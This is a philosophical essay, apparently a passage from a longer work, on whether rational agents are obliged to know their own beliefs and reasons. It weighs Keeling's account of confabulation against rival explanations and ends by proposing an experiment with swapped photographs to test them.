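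A defender might answer that "It is raining, but I have no idea whether I believe it" sounds nearly as bad. But this may be because anyone who can assert that it is raining can easily find out whether she believes it. *Speaking Sense* (Gregory 2024) discusses a theory that would support this explanation, Nico Silins's view that consciously judging that it is raining gives a person justification for thinking that she believes it. If so, someone who asserts Moore's sentence is ignoring a justification that she already has. This would explain why the sentence is absurd, and it would show that people can usually find out what they believe, but it would not show that they are required to do so.

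Shoemaker's other argument is about changing one's mind. A rational being has to update its beliefs in light of experience and remove inconsistencies among them, and he thought it could do this only if it were sensitive to what it believed. Gertler replies that an empiricist can accept this. David Armstrong thought that in introspection the brain scans itself, and that purposeful thinking would be impossible without it. A marksman has to be able to see, but sight is still a form of perception that some people lack. Similarly, a person might need a working self-scanner to count as rational.

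People also probably don't need to think about their beliefs in order to revise them. If Mara sees a notice saying that the last bus now leaves at half past ten, she only has to think about the bus to stop believing that it leaves at eleven. *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* describes a thought experiment by Annalisa Coliva about someone who can make a judgement, give evidence for it and withdraw it if necessary, but can't say whether she believes it because she doesn't have the concept of belief.

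Matthew Boyle, an agentialist, now also allows that a thinker could be rational without being able to reflect on her own mind. She might ask whether the shop is open, or whether to go there, without ever asking what she believes. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, doubts that she would reason well. When the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, she should conclude "I don't know", which is a thought about herself. She can't simply conclude "There is no evidence", since there may be plenty she hasn't seen. Roessler is probably right about adults, who often have to decide whether they know enough to act. But a small child who can't find her shoe under the bed and goes to look in the hall is responding sensibly to her own ignorance, and she may not need to think about it to do so.

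### Checking one's own reasoning

The philosopher Tyler Burge starts from the responsibilities that thinkers have. In Gertler's reconstruction, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rational agents have an obligation to satisfy certain norms, such as that beliefs should fit the evidence.
2. To satisfy some of these norms, they must reason critically about their own attitudes.
3. They can't do this unless they can know their attitudes in a way that doesn't rest on empirical support.
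4. If someone has an obligation to do something, she can do it.
5. So rational agents can know their attitudes in this way.

The conclusion is about what people can know about their attitudes, but Burge thinks critical reasoning also involves knowing one's reasons. Someone who wants to check whether a belief is well founded has to know what she based it on.

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith casts doubt on the second premise, particularly in his book *On Reflection* (2012). He thinks philosophers expect too much of reflection. Animals and unreflective people often respond well to evidence without examining their beliefs. When people do examine their beliefs, they use mental processes that can go wrong in the same ways as any others. If a belief needed checking before we could trust it, the belief that it had passed the check would need checking too. Reflection can also make things worse. If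 Mara examined her vote and concluded that the budget was her reason, she would feel surer of her choice, but she would have checked a reason she never had.

This shows that reflection doesn't guarantee good reasoning, but sometimes there is no good substitute for it. Suppose Mara discovers that a website she has read for months invents its stories. She should give up whatever she believes only because she read it there, and to do that deliberately she has to know which beliefs those are. Cases like this support Burge's second premise for reasons as well as attitudes, but they don't show that people have to examine everything they believe.

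Gertler herself disputes the third premise. Burge supports it with the example of a juror who knows that he believes the defendant is guilty and realises that the evidence is weak, but finds that he still believes it. He then has to work out how to get rid of the belief, as though it were an object outside him. Burge thinks we would always relate to our beliefs this way if we knew them only empirically. In real critical reasoning, seeing that the evidence is weak removes the belief at once.

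Gertler adds a second juror, whose belief disappears as soon as she sees that the evidence is weak. The first juror gets rid of his belief only by repeatedly imagining the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime. Gertler compares the two jurors with Sebastian Gallegos, a Marine corporal, before and after he lost an arm in Afghanistan. Before the injury, he could simply raise his arm to salute. With his new prosthetic arm, he had to think about flexing a muscle he no longer had.

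Unlike the first juror, the second can directly do what she has reason to do. But both could have learned of their belief in the same way. Each might have pictured the defendant, noticed that the image had a "guilty" feel, and inferred that he or she believed the defendant was guilty. They differ only in what happens afterwards, when they see that the evidence against the defendant is weak. So a person can reason critically about a belief even if she knows of it only through evidence.

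Burge would object that this makes the link between the juror's judgement and her belief merely causal, when it ought to be rational. Gertler answers that it can be both, because once the juror sees that the evidence is weak, she would violate a rational norm by keeping the belief. This seems right, so Burge's juror example doesn't support the third premise. Gertler accepts that agentialism might still be true for another reason. Without the third premise, Burge's argument supports only the more modest conclusion that rational agents can know their attitudes somehow.

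### Answering for a belief

Richard Moran thinks self-knowledge matters because our beliefs are commitments for which we are responsible. His account relies on the transparency method, which comes from Gareth Evans. In Evans's example, which *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020) quotes, someone asks him whether he thinks there is going to be a third world war, and he would answer by looking at world events.

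It is puzzling that this method should work. The build-up of armies is evidence about whether there will be a war, but it doesn't seem to be evidence about what Evans believes. Some empiricists reply that the method is reliable because nobody can use "there will be a war" as a premise without believing it, so anyone who moves from that premise to "I believe there will be a war" will be right. Barnett, in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, criticises accounts that treat the method as such an inference, because the premise usually gives poor support to the conclusion. If it is raining on some remote island, that is hardly evidence that I believe it is.

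Moran explains this by claiming that a rational agent has the right to assume that her thinking about a subject determines what she believes about it. He contrasts her with Sartre's example of a gambler who has decided to quit, but then looks at his own record and tries to predict whether he will. By treating this as an open question, the gambler stops treating the decision as his to make. We can hold him to "I will quit" if he says it as a commitment, but if he says it as a forecast and keeps gambling, he was merely mistaken.

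Boyle makes a similar point about belief. He says that if someone worked out her beliefs from evidence about herself, he would ask to speak to "the believer herself, not just to her biographer". This is a good reason to think that people must be able to answer for their beliefs. When Mara tells a friend that the last bus leaves at eleven, the friend wants to know about the bus, and expects Mara to check the timetable again if it turns out she may be wrong.

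Moran's claim that we have a right to assume our beliefs follow our thinking is more doubtful. In *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), the philosopher Quassim Cassam argues that accounts like Moran's suit an idealised creature that always believes what its reasons support. Real people cling to beliefs after the evidence for them has gone, as Burge's juror did. If such a person answers a question about what she believes by considering what is true, she may report a belief that she ought to have but doesn't.

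Lawlor (2008), in *Knowing Beliefs, Seeking Causes*, gives the example of Cora, who has every reason to think that blue-eyed people are as intelligent as brown-eyed people and would sincerely say so if asked. But she reacts badly to blue-eyed people and tends to treat them as inferior. Lawlor thinks that Cora believes they are inferior, and that she can discover this only by asking what would cause her reactions. On Lawlor's view, people often use both evidence about whether a belief is true and evidence about what would explain their reactions. In another of Lawlor's examples, Owen leaves a conversation irritated and keeps replaying his colleague's tone of voice. He concludes that he believes his colleague was dismissive, partly because the tone was dismissive and partly because that belief would explain his irritation.

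Agentialists grant that people can know some of their attitudes only by observation, and they could say that Cora's prejudice is one of these. They could also say that she believes in equality and that her reactions come from something other than belief. But even then, the transparency method would have missed something important about her mind. Cora can give good reasons for the view that eye colour makes no difference to intelligence, but that doesn't help her find out why she never promotes anyone with blue eyes.

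Working and arguing with other people gives us a further reason to want self-knowledge. Shoemaker argued that people who work together have to tell each other what they believe and intend, which would be inefficient if each of them had to work it out from their own behaviour. Charles Siewert replied that animals might cooperate perfectly well just by showing their attitudes, although they couldn't justify their actions without being able to say what they wanted and believed. *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* adds the case of Maya, who wants to convince Roman that climate change threatens civilisation. If Roman knew her mind as well as she does, he might persuade her that she didn't believe this, and she would then see no disagreement to argue about. These arguments show that self-knowledge is useful, but not that rationality requires it, since a good memory is also useful and forgetful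 people aren't irrational.

### From "what do I believe?" to "why?"

None of this yet explains how a rational agent could know her reasons. Boyle suggests an answer in *'Making up Your Mind' and the Activity of Reason* (2011). Someone who reasons "there are grey clouds, so it will rain" can normally tell that she believes it will rain and that she believes it because of the clouds. She needs no further evidence about herself, since she has just drawn the conclusion from that premise.

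But people can usually say why they believe things they concluded long ago. In *The transparency method and knowing our reasons*, Keeling (2019) considers how Boyle's suggestion might extend to these beliefs. Perhaps a person who wants to know why she believes it will rain asks herself again whether it will rain, and notices which reasons lead her to the answer. Keeling rejects this in favour of the method described earlier, in which the person asks only what good reasons there are to believe it will rain.

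The two methods sound alike, but *Knowing Our Reasons* (Keeling 2018) gives three reasons to think that people use the second. First, if people reopened the whole question, they would sometimes change their minds and answer "Why do you believe that?" with "Actually, I don't", which they rarely do. Second, they would sometimes conclude that it will rain without thinking of a reason, and so fail to answer the question. Third, deciding again whether something is true is a roundabout way to find out why one believes it, and people tend to prefer short cuts.

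Keeling also has to explain why the reason that comes to mind should be the person's own, since many good reasons may have played no part in her belief. She thinks that a person's real reason will tend to come to mind first. The person may have thought about it when she formed the belief, and people usually base their beliefs on the reasons they consider strongest. A reason that still influences her thinking may also be easier to recall. Keeling admits that this is an empirical claim. It is more plausible for considered beliefs than for snap choices like the stocking shoppers'.

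The method is also limited as a way to explain past choices, because Keeling intends it to reveal a person's reasons for holding an attitude now, not her reasons for first forming it. If Mara asks herself what is good about the second proposal, she may learn why she supports it today, but she can't assume that she voted for it for the same reason.

Cassam objects that people can know their reasons and still not know why they believe something. His example is Oliver, a gullible conspiracy theorist who thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. Oliver can explain his reasoning, but Cassam thinks his gullibility explains the belief better, because it accounts for why such poor arguments appeal to him. Keeling replies that reasons are informative even when they aren't the whole explanation. A cat on the other side of the road helps explain why Julia crossed it, even if she also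 has a general tendency to seek out cats. Keeling is right that Oliver knows something about why he holds his belief. But Oliver most needs to know that he is gullible, and he could give good reasons for his belief without discovering this.

### Could someone have a reason that she can't discover?

In 2022 Keeling went further and argued that believing for a reason is nearly self-intimating. A condition is self-intimating if anyone in it is in a position to know that she is. Keeling claims that if someone believes one thing for the reason that another is true, she can form a justified true belief that this is her reason. The claim covers only people with the necessary concepts and reasoning abilities, which most adults have. They don't have to think about their reasons all the time, but they must be able to identify them if the question comes up.

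The argument has two premises. The first is that if someone believes something for a reason, the reason makes the belief intelligible to her, so that she doesn't just find herself with it. The second is that a reason can do this only if she can identify it as hers.

Keeling supports the first premise with a series of examples. Norman, a character invented by the philosopher Laurence BonJour, has a reliable sixth sense that he knows nothing about. One day it makes him believe that the president is in New York, without his knowing why. He clearly has no reason for his belief. Clara reads in the newspaper that the president is in town and recognises that this is good evidence, but she doesn't form the belief. That afternoon, she too develops a sixth sense, and it gives her the belief. She knows of a good reason for her belief but, like Norman, has no idea why she holds it.

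Oscar is a harder case. Like Carl, he has OCD and always believes that tables are dirty. Today the table is covered in crumbs. Because his medication has started to work early, his belief about the crumbs is helping to sustain his belief that the table is dirty. He doesn't know this and assumes that the belief that the table is dirty comes from his disorder, as usual. Keeling thinks that the crumbs aren't his reason. Someone who thinks that a reason is simply a cause of the right kind could say that the crumbs are his reason and that Oscar is mistaken about himself. The argument depends heavily on which description is correct.

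Forgotten reasons are another possible counterexample. Lizzy once accepted a philosophical theory because of an argument she can no longer remember. Keeling says the argument is no longer her reason, and that she now believes the theory because she remembers having had good evidence for it. Suki has four reasons for disliking a politician but can think of only three when asked. Keeling says the fourth is still one of her reasons because it will come back to her with a little time or a hint. But if someone has repressed a motive so thoroughly that she can't become aware of it, Keeling says it is not a reason for which she believes anything.

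A critic may suspect that Keeling has made the claim true by definition, since any influence a person can't discover doesn't count as her reason. Keeling's justification is that reasons are supposed to help us believe responsibly, and nobody can check a reason she can't find. But a person's thinking may still depend on good evidence that she can't identify, and whether we call that evidence her reason is partly a matter of choice.

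Even if Keeling is right that people can identify any reason they have, they can still confabulate. They may credit themselves with reasons they don't have, and they may not be able to tell when they have none. If Keeling is right, Mara had no reason for her vote, rather than a hidden one she failed to discover.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson's best-known objection to claims of this kind is an argument about feeling cold. Suppose a woman feels freezing at dawn and warms up so slowly that by noon she feels hot. Divide the morning into thousands of moments, numbered from 0 to n, each so short that she can't notice any change from one to the next. All morning she keeps asking herself whether she feels cold, so that she knows it whenever she is in a position to know it. Now consider two claims about any moment i:

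1. If she feels cold at moment i, she knows at moment i that she feels cold.
2. If she knows at moment i that she feels cold, she feels cold at moment i + 1.

The first claim would be true if feeling cold were self-intimating. The second follows from the idea that someone who knows something couldn't easily have been wrong about it. At the next moment she feels almost the same and is almost as confident that she feels cold. If she no longer felt cold then, her confidence a moment earlier would have been too close to error to count as knowledge. Together, the claims imply that if she feels cold at any moment, she also feels cold at the next one. Since she feels cold at dawn, she would still feel cold at noon. But she feels hot at noon, so one of the claims must be false, and Williamson thinks it is the first.

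The argument applies to any mental state that comes and goes gradually, not just feeling cold. It threatens the idea that we can always know whether we are in such a state, including a belief that slowly gives way to doubt. Our reasons for a belief can fade gradually too. On Monday, Mara may expect a wet weekend only because of a forecast, and by Friday only because of the clouds.

Keeling's 2022 claim avoids Williamson's argument because it concerns only justified true belief, which might easily have been false, so the second claim wouldn't apply to it. But Keeling also accepts the stronger view that people are in a position to know their reasons, with beliefs that couldn't easily have been false, and the argument does threaten that view. It is a much weaker objection to a requirement that people normally be able to know what they believe. The woman may be unable to tell how she feels for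 part of the morning, but she has no difficulty at dawn.

### What kind of failure is it?

In *Knowing Our Reasons*, Keeling defends an obligation to explain our attitudes by citing our motivating reasons, and to do so knowledgeably. The evidence is how people react when someone doesn't do this. If you ask a friend why she believes it will rain and she says "No reason", or talks about her visual system, you will think something is wrong. Keeling accepts some exceptions. A person can say she doesn't know why she believes the Battle of Hastings was in 1066, because everyone will assume she learned it somewhere and has forgotten the details. And she can have "no reason" for stirring her tea clockwise, since she had to pick one direction.

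These reactions show that we expect people to know their reasons, but they don't show what kind of failure it is when people don't. It doesn't seem to be the most familiar kind of irrationality, in which a person's attitudes conflict. Unlike someone who believes that a shop is both open and closed, someone who doesn't know why she thinks it is open may have no conflicting beliefs. She would be irrational if she realised that she had no grounds for her belief and kept it anyway, but then the problem would be the belief, not her ignorance of herself.

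Whether someone deserves blame depends on what she could reasonably have done. Mara was not at fault for not knowing what decided her vote. Neither is the recruiter until someone shows him that he favours certain surnames, but if he then refuses to look at his past decisions, his ignorance is partly his fault. A person can also be irrational without being to blame. Burge's juror irrationally goes on believing something he knows he has no good evidence for, but he works hard to get rid of the belief. Gertler suggests that he arguably deserves as much credit as the juror who gave hers up at once.

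In many cases, then, lack of self-knowledge is best described as a shortcoming. It leaves a person less able to correct her beliefs or explain herself to others, though she may have done nothing wrong. Some philosophers would say she has still failed to meet an obligation, which raises the question of whether an obligation can bind someone who cannot meet it.

We can clearly have an obligation that we can't meet at will. Hieronymi (2009) notes in *Believing at Will* that many philosophers hold that we can't believe things at will, and that many of them think this is a deep fact about belief. Nobody can start believing that it is raining just because she has decided to. If obligations applied only to what we can do at will, we would have none about what to believe. Yet we criticise a man who thinks without any evidence that his neighbour is a thief, and we don't excuse him on the grounds that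 he can't drop the belief at will. He can still respond to evidence, and that seems to be enough for the obligation to apply to him.

When a person lacks the information or capacity she would need to know her own mind, we could say that she is still obliged to know it, in the way that a bankrupt still owes money he can't pay. The obligation would then be more like a standard that good thinkers meet than an instruction she could follow. But Burge can't accept obligations of this kind, because his argument infers what rational agents can do from what they ought to do. If people can have obligations they can't meet, the fact that we ought to reason critically about our attitudes doesn't show that we can know them.

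Keeling's obligation presents the same choice. When Mara's colleague asked why she had voted as she did, she had no motivating reason to give. Either the obligation didn't apply to her, or no answer could have met it. She could truthfully have said "I don't know", but at a meeting where everyone had just voted on how to spend money, that would have sounded like admitting that she shouldn't have voted.

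## Is confabulation an attempt to meet that requirement?

Mara did not say "I don't know", and according to Keeling, people in her position often don't, because they believe they have an obligation to know their reasons. They want to have met this obligation, and when they have no reason to give, this desire leads them to believe they have one. If Keeling is right, Mara's answer shows that she cares about knowing her own mind, even though she has just failed to do so.

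Keeling calls the obligation to knowledgeably cite one's motivating reasons the knowledgeable reasons explanation (KRE) obligation. A lucky guess doesn't meet it. Keeling means it as a rational obligation, not a moral one, so someone who can't say why she expects rain hasn't wronged anyone.

Keeling says that the desire to have met this obligation may be no more than a tendency, and accepts describing it as a desire to *believe* that one has met it. This desire explains why Mara gives an answer when she could have admitted ignorance, and why she mentions the budget, which is a plausible reason for a vote, rather than the running order, which isn't.

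### How a desire could produce a false belief

Keeling also tentatively suggests a mechanism, taken from Mele's account of self-deception, in which a desire biases how a person handles evidence. The person gives too much weight to evidence for what they want to be true, pays less attention to other evidence, and looks for new evidence where they are likely to find support.

Mele explains this by ordinary habits of thought. People give more weight to vivid information, and wanting something to be true makes the evidence for it more vivid. They also treat examples that come easily to mind as typical, and vivid examples come to mind easily. People testing an idea also tend to look for evidence that would confirm it. Pleasant ideas occur to them more readily than unpleasant ones, so they tend to test and confirm the pleasant ones.

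Mara has some evidence that the budget was her reason. A realistic budget is a good reason to support a proposal, and people often act for reasons they never spelled out to themselves. She also has evidence against it, since she can't remember comparing the budgets and may know that other people at such meetings vote for whatever they heard last. On this account, her desire makes her overrate the first kind of evidence and neglect the second, so she doesn't have to recognise the truth and then hide it from herself.

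An inferentialist could accept all this and say that the desire biases Mara's inference about herself. But inferentialists generally treat everyday confabulations as honest mistakes that people would make even without such a desire. We can therefore apply Mele's test for self-deception here too, by asking whether Mara would still have cited the budget if she had no wish to have known her reason.

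### Three facts to explain

Keeling thinks a theory of everyday confabulation should explain why people cite motivating reasons in particular. In the survey with reversed statements, for example, two people had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. When they found the opposite rating on their form, they defended it by saying that innocent people should never get hurt. Neither said their parents had raised them to believe this. Hall and colleagues think such swaps may change people's attitudes. Keeling replies that people would still be wrong about why they held the new attitude, since they would hold it because of the trick.

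In several studies, Wilson, Dunn, Kraft and Lisle (1989) asked people to think about why they had certain attitudes, telling them that this was to help them organise their thoughts and that no one would ever read what they wrote. Keeling reports that people confabulated anyway, and concludes that they weren't trying to impress anyone. But Keeling doesn't say how the researchers knew that the private answers were false, which is hard to show even when people answer aloud. Some participants may also have doubted the promise, or written as if for a reader out of habit.

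Keeling also claims that people mistakenly credit themselves with motivating reasons more readily than they mistakenly credit others with them. Keeling admits that nobody had tested this directly, but supports it with research on two related questions.

In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), Malle, Knobe and Nelson compared how people explain their own actions with how others explain them. They distinguished a person's reasons from the background to those reasons. If Kim didn't vote, "she thought none of the candidates was trustworthy" gives a reason, while "she is lazy" gives background, because Kim presumably didn't think "I am lazy, therefore I shouldn't vote."

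In the study Keeling relies on, 50 students each described a conflict with a partner, friend or parent. An experimenter asked each student to explain eight to ten things that the student or the other person had done or felt. Other students, who were strangers to the first group, listened to the recordings and explained the same events. The original students gave an average of 1.82 reasons and 0.36 background explanations for each of their own intentional actions. The strangers gave 1.46 and 0.62 for the same actions.

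Keeling adds that this difference appears whether or not the observer knows the person, but the study doesn't quite show that. The original students explained their friends' and relatives' actions in much the same way as strangers did, but these were different actions from their own, so Malle's team did not compare the two directly.

In all six of the team's studies, people gave relatively more reasons for their own actions than for other people's. But the researchers didn't check whether the explanations were true, and they suspect the difference is partly due to people remembering their own reasons. Someone who correctly remembers an extra reason isn't confabulating. Keeling supposes that at least some of the reasons people gave for their own actions were false, since people do confabulate. That is likely, but it doesn't show that people give false reasons more often for their own actions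 than for other people's.

Keeling also relies on the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to notice biases less in themselves than in others. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 20 pairs of Stanford students a fake test of social intelligence, in which they matched 18 photographs of people with their self-descriptions. The experimenter randomly gave one student in each pair a score of 14 and the other a score of 6. Both then rated the test's validity. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test more valid, with average ratings of 4.53 and 2.13 out of 7.

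The researchers then explained that people tend to prefer tests on which they do well, and asked how much each student's score had influenced her opinion of the test. In those 15 pairs, students rated the score's influence on their partner at 4.30 out of 7 on average, and on themselves at 3.57. Nearly all of this difference came from students with high scores, who gave average ratings of 5.00 for their partner and 3.67 for themselves. Students with low scores gave similar ratings for both, at 3.60 and 3.40. A second question, about whether each opinion reflected a "self-protective" tendency, produced a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

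These students said how much a score had influenced an opinion, but they did not give anyone's reasons for holding it. Keeling expects that, if asked, they would have explained their own opinion by citing reasons and their partner's by citing the score. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

Keeling mentions two other findings that give better support for the difference between self and other. Nisbett and Wilson described people who accepted that an experimenter might have manipulated how much electric shock others would tolerate, but not how much they themselves would. Gilbert and Mulkay (1984) found that scientists presented their own position as simply what nature shows, but attributed their opponents' errors to facts about them as people. Still, the best-supported of Keeling's three facts is that people cite reasons.

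### Embarrassment, causes and misleading evidence

Hirstein has suggested that people confabulate partly to avoid saying "I don't know", especially about things that people normally know. Bortolotti and Cox add that others reward a confident answer. This explains why people would treat themselves differently from others, since nobody expects Mara to know why a stranger voted as he did. Keeling rejects the explanation because people also confabulate in private. But habits learned in company can persist when people are alone, just as many people who eat by themselves still use a knife and fork. People who confabulate in private aren't trying to impress an audience, but they may have learned to give reasons because it was embarrassing not to.

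Max Coltheart (2017), whose view Bergamaschi Ganapini discusses, attributes confabulation to a general human drive for causal understanding. He builds on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that people find it unsettling to lack an explanation and satisfying to find one. The relief of having a plausible answer outweighs any worry about its truth. Such a drive would operate just as well in private.

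It is less clear why a drive to explain everything would lead people to cite reasons. When the interviewer in the stockings study suggested position as a cause of the shoppers' choices, nearly all of them rejected it. Bergamaschi Ganapini thinks they did so because they were confident that they had chosen rationally, and position is no reason to prefer a pair of stockings. Coltheart could reply that position just seemed an unlikely cause. But such a drive gives us no reason to expect people to explain their own attitudes differently from other people's.

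Inferentialists can also account for private confabulation, but they have the same difficulty explaining why people treat themselves differently from others. Wilson has suggested that our extra evidence about ourselves, such as our thoughts and feelings, sometimes misleads us. According to Keeling, Pronin and Kugler (2007) tested a related idea by repeating the fake-test experiment and giving some students a report of what the other student had been thinking while judging the test. The report barely changed how much they thought the other student's score had influenced her judgment.

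Keeling concludes that extra evidence doesn't cause the blind spot. But Pronin (2007) says that people rely heavily on introspection when they judge their own bias, although bias tends to be unconscious. Perhaps people trust introspective evidence only when it is their own. A student who introspects and finds no sign of bias may conclude that she is unbiased, but be unconvinced when someone else reports the same. She would then treat herself differently from others even if she had no desire to have met an obligation. This explanation doesn't entirely rescue inferentialism, because inferentialists would have to explain why people weigh their own introspection so differently from other people's reports of theirs.

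Other results from Pronin, Lin and Ross suggest that the blind spot has more than one cause. Students thought they were less prone than their classmates to biases that are hard to notice in oneself, but not to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a job would take. If they had just wanted to look good, they could have denied these faults too. In a survey of 76 airport travellers, people claimed to be less prone than others both to biases that are hard to notice and to biases that reflect badly on a person. These were mostly the same biases, so the researchers couldn't separate the two causes.

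Cox's explanation may be a more serious competitor to Keeling's. A shopper who asks herself what is good about the pair she chose will cite a reason, even in private. She couldn't use the same method to explain a stranger's choice, because he may not care about the things she thinks are good. Cox can explain all this without supposing that the shopper wants to have met an obligation.

Keeling replies that confabulators overlook evidence that they had no reason, which suggests that they have a motive for overlooking it. This reply is weaker than it looks, because nothing in particular prompts someone who is thinking about the stockings to ask whether she remembers comparing them. But she should still notice that the pairs look the same, and a desire to find a reason would help explain why she doesn't.

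### Confabulations as arguments

Bergamaschi Ganapini thinks that a confabulation is part of an argument, and that most theories are wrong to treat it mainly as a report about one's own mind. On this view, when Mara says that the budget was more realistic, she is trying to show that her vote was correct, and what this implies about her psychology is secondary.

One of her examples is a patient whom Moscovitch described, a 61-year-old man with a damaged memory who had been married for over 30 years. He said he had been married for about four months. When someone pointed out that he had four grown-up children, he said they were adopted. He was defending his belief against an objection, not explaining how he had come to hold it.

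She also uses the interviews about the brother and sister. A student just reporting what had led to her judgement could have said that inbreeding had been her reason and that she now saw it was a poor one. Instead, students typically looked for another reason, as someone trying to defend the judgement would.

Bergamaschi Ganapini bases her account on a theory of reasoning by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. People depend on what others tell them, so they need to detect unreliable speakers, and speakers need to persuade a wary audience. According to Mercier and Sperber, the ability to reason evolved for this purpose. It produces arguments for what we already think, and is much better at finding support than mistakes. If this ability also produces confabulations, that would explain why they are often poorly supported and why the confabulator doesn't notice. It would also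 explain why people confabulate less about others, whose choices they usually have no interest in defending.

It is harder to see why people would argue when nobody is listening. Bergamaschi Ganapini answers that people also reason to prepare for challenges that might come later. This is reasonable, because a capacity can keep operating when it isn't serving its purpose, just as a cat that has never gone hungry will still stalk a ball of wool. But if people prepare arguments for every possible challenge, private confabulation can't be evidence against the theory. To be testable, the theory needs an account of when people prepare them. For example, it could predict that people confabulate more in private about opinions they may have to defend than about equally serious opinions they expect never to discuss, whereas Keeling's obligation applies equally to both.

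Another of Malle and colleagues' studies fits Bergamaschi Ganapini's view better than Keeling's. People told a story from their own lives and then explained some of their actions to a research assistant. Observers listened to the story and explained the same actions. The researchers asked some participants to make the person in the story look good. Observers gave an average of 1.04 reasons for each intentional action without this instruction and 1.81 with it, about as many as people normally gave for their own actions (1.79).

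A wish to present someone favourably can explain why these observers gave more reasons, but the KRE obligation can't, because it concerns only one's own attitudes. However, the study had only 29 pairs, and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The observers were also following an instruction, so they may not have believed everything they said. People who were trying to make themselves look good gave slightly more reasons than usual, but also more background explanations. They may already have been presenting themselves favourably without the instruction, or just remembering their reasons.

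Keeling's account better explains why confabulators claim the reason they give as their own. Mara could have argued for the proposal without saying why she voted for it. "The budget is more realistic, though that isn't why I voted for it" would have been a good argument. Bergamaschi Ganapini replies that when we argue for something we think, we present our premises as the basis on which we think it, and not just as support for it. That may be true, but then Mara is also trying to show that she has a certain reason, which is close to what Keeling says she wants.

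### Do people think they have this obligation?

People may cite reasons because the experimenter asks for them. As Sandis has complained, researchers are often careless about how they word their questions. Hall and colleagues report asking people to explain "the reasoning behind their ratings" and, in a similar study, to "discuss and justify" them. Anyone who answers such a request with a reason is only doing as asked. Other questions were more neutral, such as the interviewer's in the stockings study, "Could you tell me why you chose that one?"

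Keeling replies that Malle's participants presumably heard the same question about themselves as observers heard about them, yet answered differently. Malle and colleagues did ask matching questions, such as "Why did you feel that way?" and "Why did she feel that way?" But people can use the same words to request different things. Someone who asks "Why did you do that?" is often asking the other person to justify himself, and we can't ask a bystander to do that for something another person did.

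Malle's team also recorded 76 students talking in pairs about upsetting or confusing events, and picked out their explanations. The students again gave relatively more reasons for their own actions than for other people's, whether they were talking to a friend or a stranger. So the pattern doesn't depend on an experimenter's wording, although people in conversation also expect each other to justify what they do.

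Keeling cites our reactions to answers like "No reason", and to answers that do explain the attitude, as evidence that ordinary people accept the KRE obligation. Suppose someone prefers an expensive yogurt to the supermarket's own brand, and explains that the advertising made it look sophisticated and she wants to be sophisticated. Keeling says we would think something was wrong. Keeling's *Confabulation and Rationality of Self-knowledge* gives the similar example of someone who says he expects rain because he is generally pessimistic.

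But these two people may understand themselves very well. If we criticise them, it seems to be for having a silly preference or a badly supported belief, not for failing to know why they have it. So our reaction may reflect a simpler rule, that people should base their attitudes on good reasons.

Keeling considers this simpler rule and argues that it can't explain why people confabulate. Someone who cared only about having followed it could say "I don't know" without admitting that she had no reason, since she might have one that she isn't aware of. But Keeling argued in 2022 that people who believe something for a reason can nearly always identify it. If that is right, and people have some sense that it is, a person who has tried and failed to find her reason has good evidence that she has none. Saying "I don't know" a few seconds after choosing would then come close to admitting that she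 chose for no reason. The simpler rule would give her a motive to avoid saying it, and we wouldn't need a separate obligation to know one's reasons.

Keeling thinks people can believe that they ought to know their reasons without ever having thought about the KRE obligation. Similarly, if someone would kill one person to save five, we might say she believes in bringing about the greatest happiness, though she has never put it that way. Some people may not believe they ought to know their reasons at all, and Keeling accepts that this calls for empirical research. If the theory is right, people who hold others to the obligation more strictly should generally confabulate more themselves.

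We could also test whether confabulation involves a desire. Keeling supports the idea that it does by noting that people generally like to see themselves in a good light, and mentions a disputed finding that depressed people do this less. If confabulation depends on such a desire, depressed people should also confabulate less.

Finally, Keeling argues that if people systematically believe they have the obligation, this is evidence that they do. Otherwise we would have to explain why they are all mistaken. But Keeling already thinks people are often mistaken about their reasons, so it shouldn't be surprising if they were mistaken about their obligations too.

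A belief is evidence for its own truth only if people would be less likely to hold it if it were false. If there were a 90 per cent chance that people would believe in the obligation whether or not it existed, their belief would be no evidence that it exists. The chance may well be similar in both cases, because a group that expects its members to explain themselves can more easily tell whose word to rely on, and so might teach its children to give reasons whether or not rationality requires it. This doesn't affect Keeling's explanation of confabulation, which requires only that people believe they have the obligation, but it does weaken the further argument from confabulation to agentialism.

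### An experiment that could separate the theories

An experiment with swapped photographs could test several of these theories at once. Choosers would pick the more attractive of two faces and then be handed the photograph of the face they had rejected. An observer paired with each chooser would watch a recording that didn't show the swap and then hold the same photograph. Choosers would answer the question "Why did you choose this one?" and observers would answer "Why did she choose this one?" Everyone would write their answer on an unsigned slip and drop it into a box with hundreds of others.

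The researchers would count the answers that named a feature only the swapped-in face had. Such an answer is false whether the chooser or the observer gives it, so comparing how often each gives one would test Keeling's claim that people make this mistake more readily about themselves.

Half of each group would first read a notice: "Nobody expects you to know the answer. If no reason comes to mind, please write that." The theories differ on which group would give more false reasons and what effect the notice would have.

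| Explanation of confabulation | Who would give more false reasons | Effect of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken inference | Both groups about equally | Similar in both groups |
| Avoiding embarrassment | Few in either group, as the slips are unsigned | Little in either group |
| Drive for causal understanding | Both groups about equally | Little in either group |
| Arguments that justify a choice | Choosers | Little, as choosers still have a choice to defend |
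| Looking for what is good about the choice | Choosers | Similar in both groups |
| Desire to have met the KRE obligation | Choosers | A large fall, mainly among choosers |

To test Bergamaschi Ganapini's view against Cox's, the researchers could ask some choosers to list the photograph's good points before explaining their choice. If choosers mainly want to defend the choice, they would already have done that by listing its good points, and should feel less need to claim those points as their reasons. If they find their reasons by looking for good points, they would have several in mind and should claim them more often.

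Some choosers would notice the swap, and the researchers would have to exclude them. The remaining choosers would probably have had weaker preferences, so the researchers should also exclude the observers matched with those who noticed. It would also be hard to know whether the notice had worked, because one sentence may not override a lifelong expectation that people can explain themselves. If the notice made no difference, Keeling could say that the choosers still felt the obligation. But if it greatly reduced false reasons among choosers and hardly affected observers, the result would be hard to explain with most of the other theories.

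## Can a confabulated explanation still be useful or binding?

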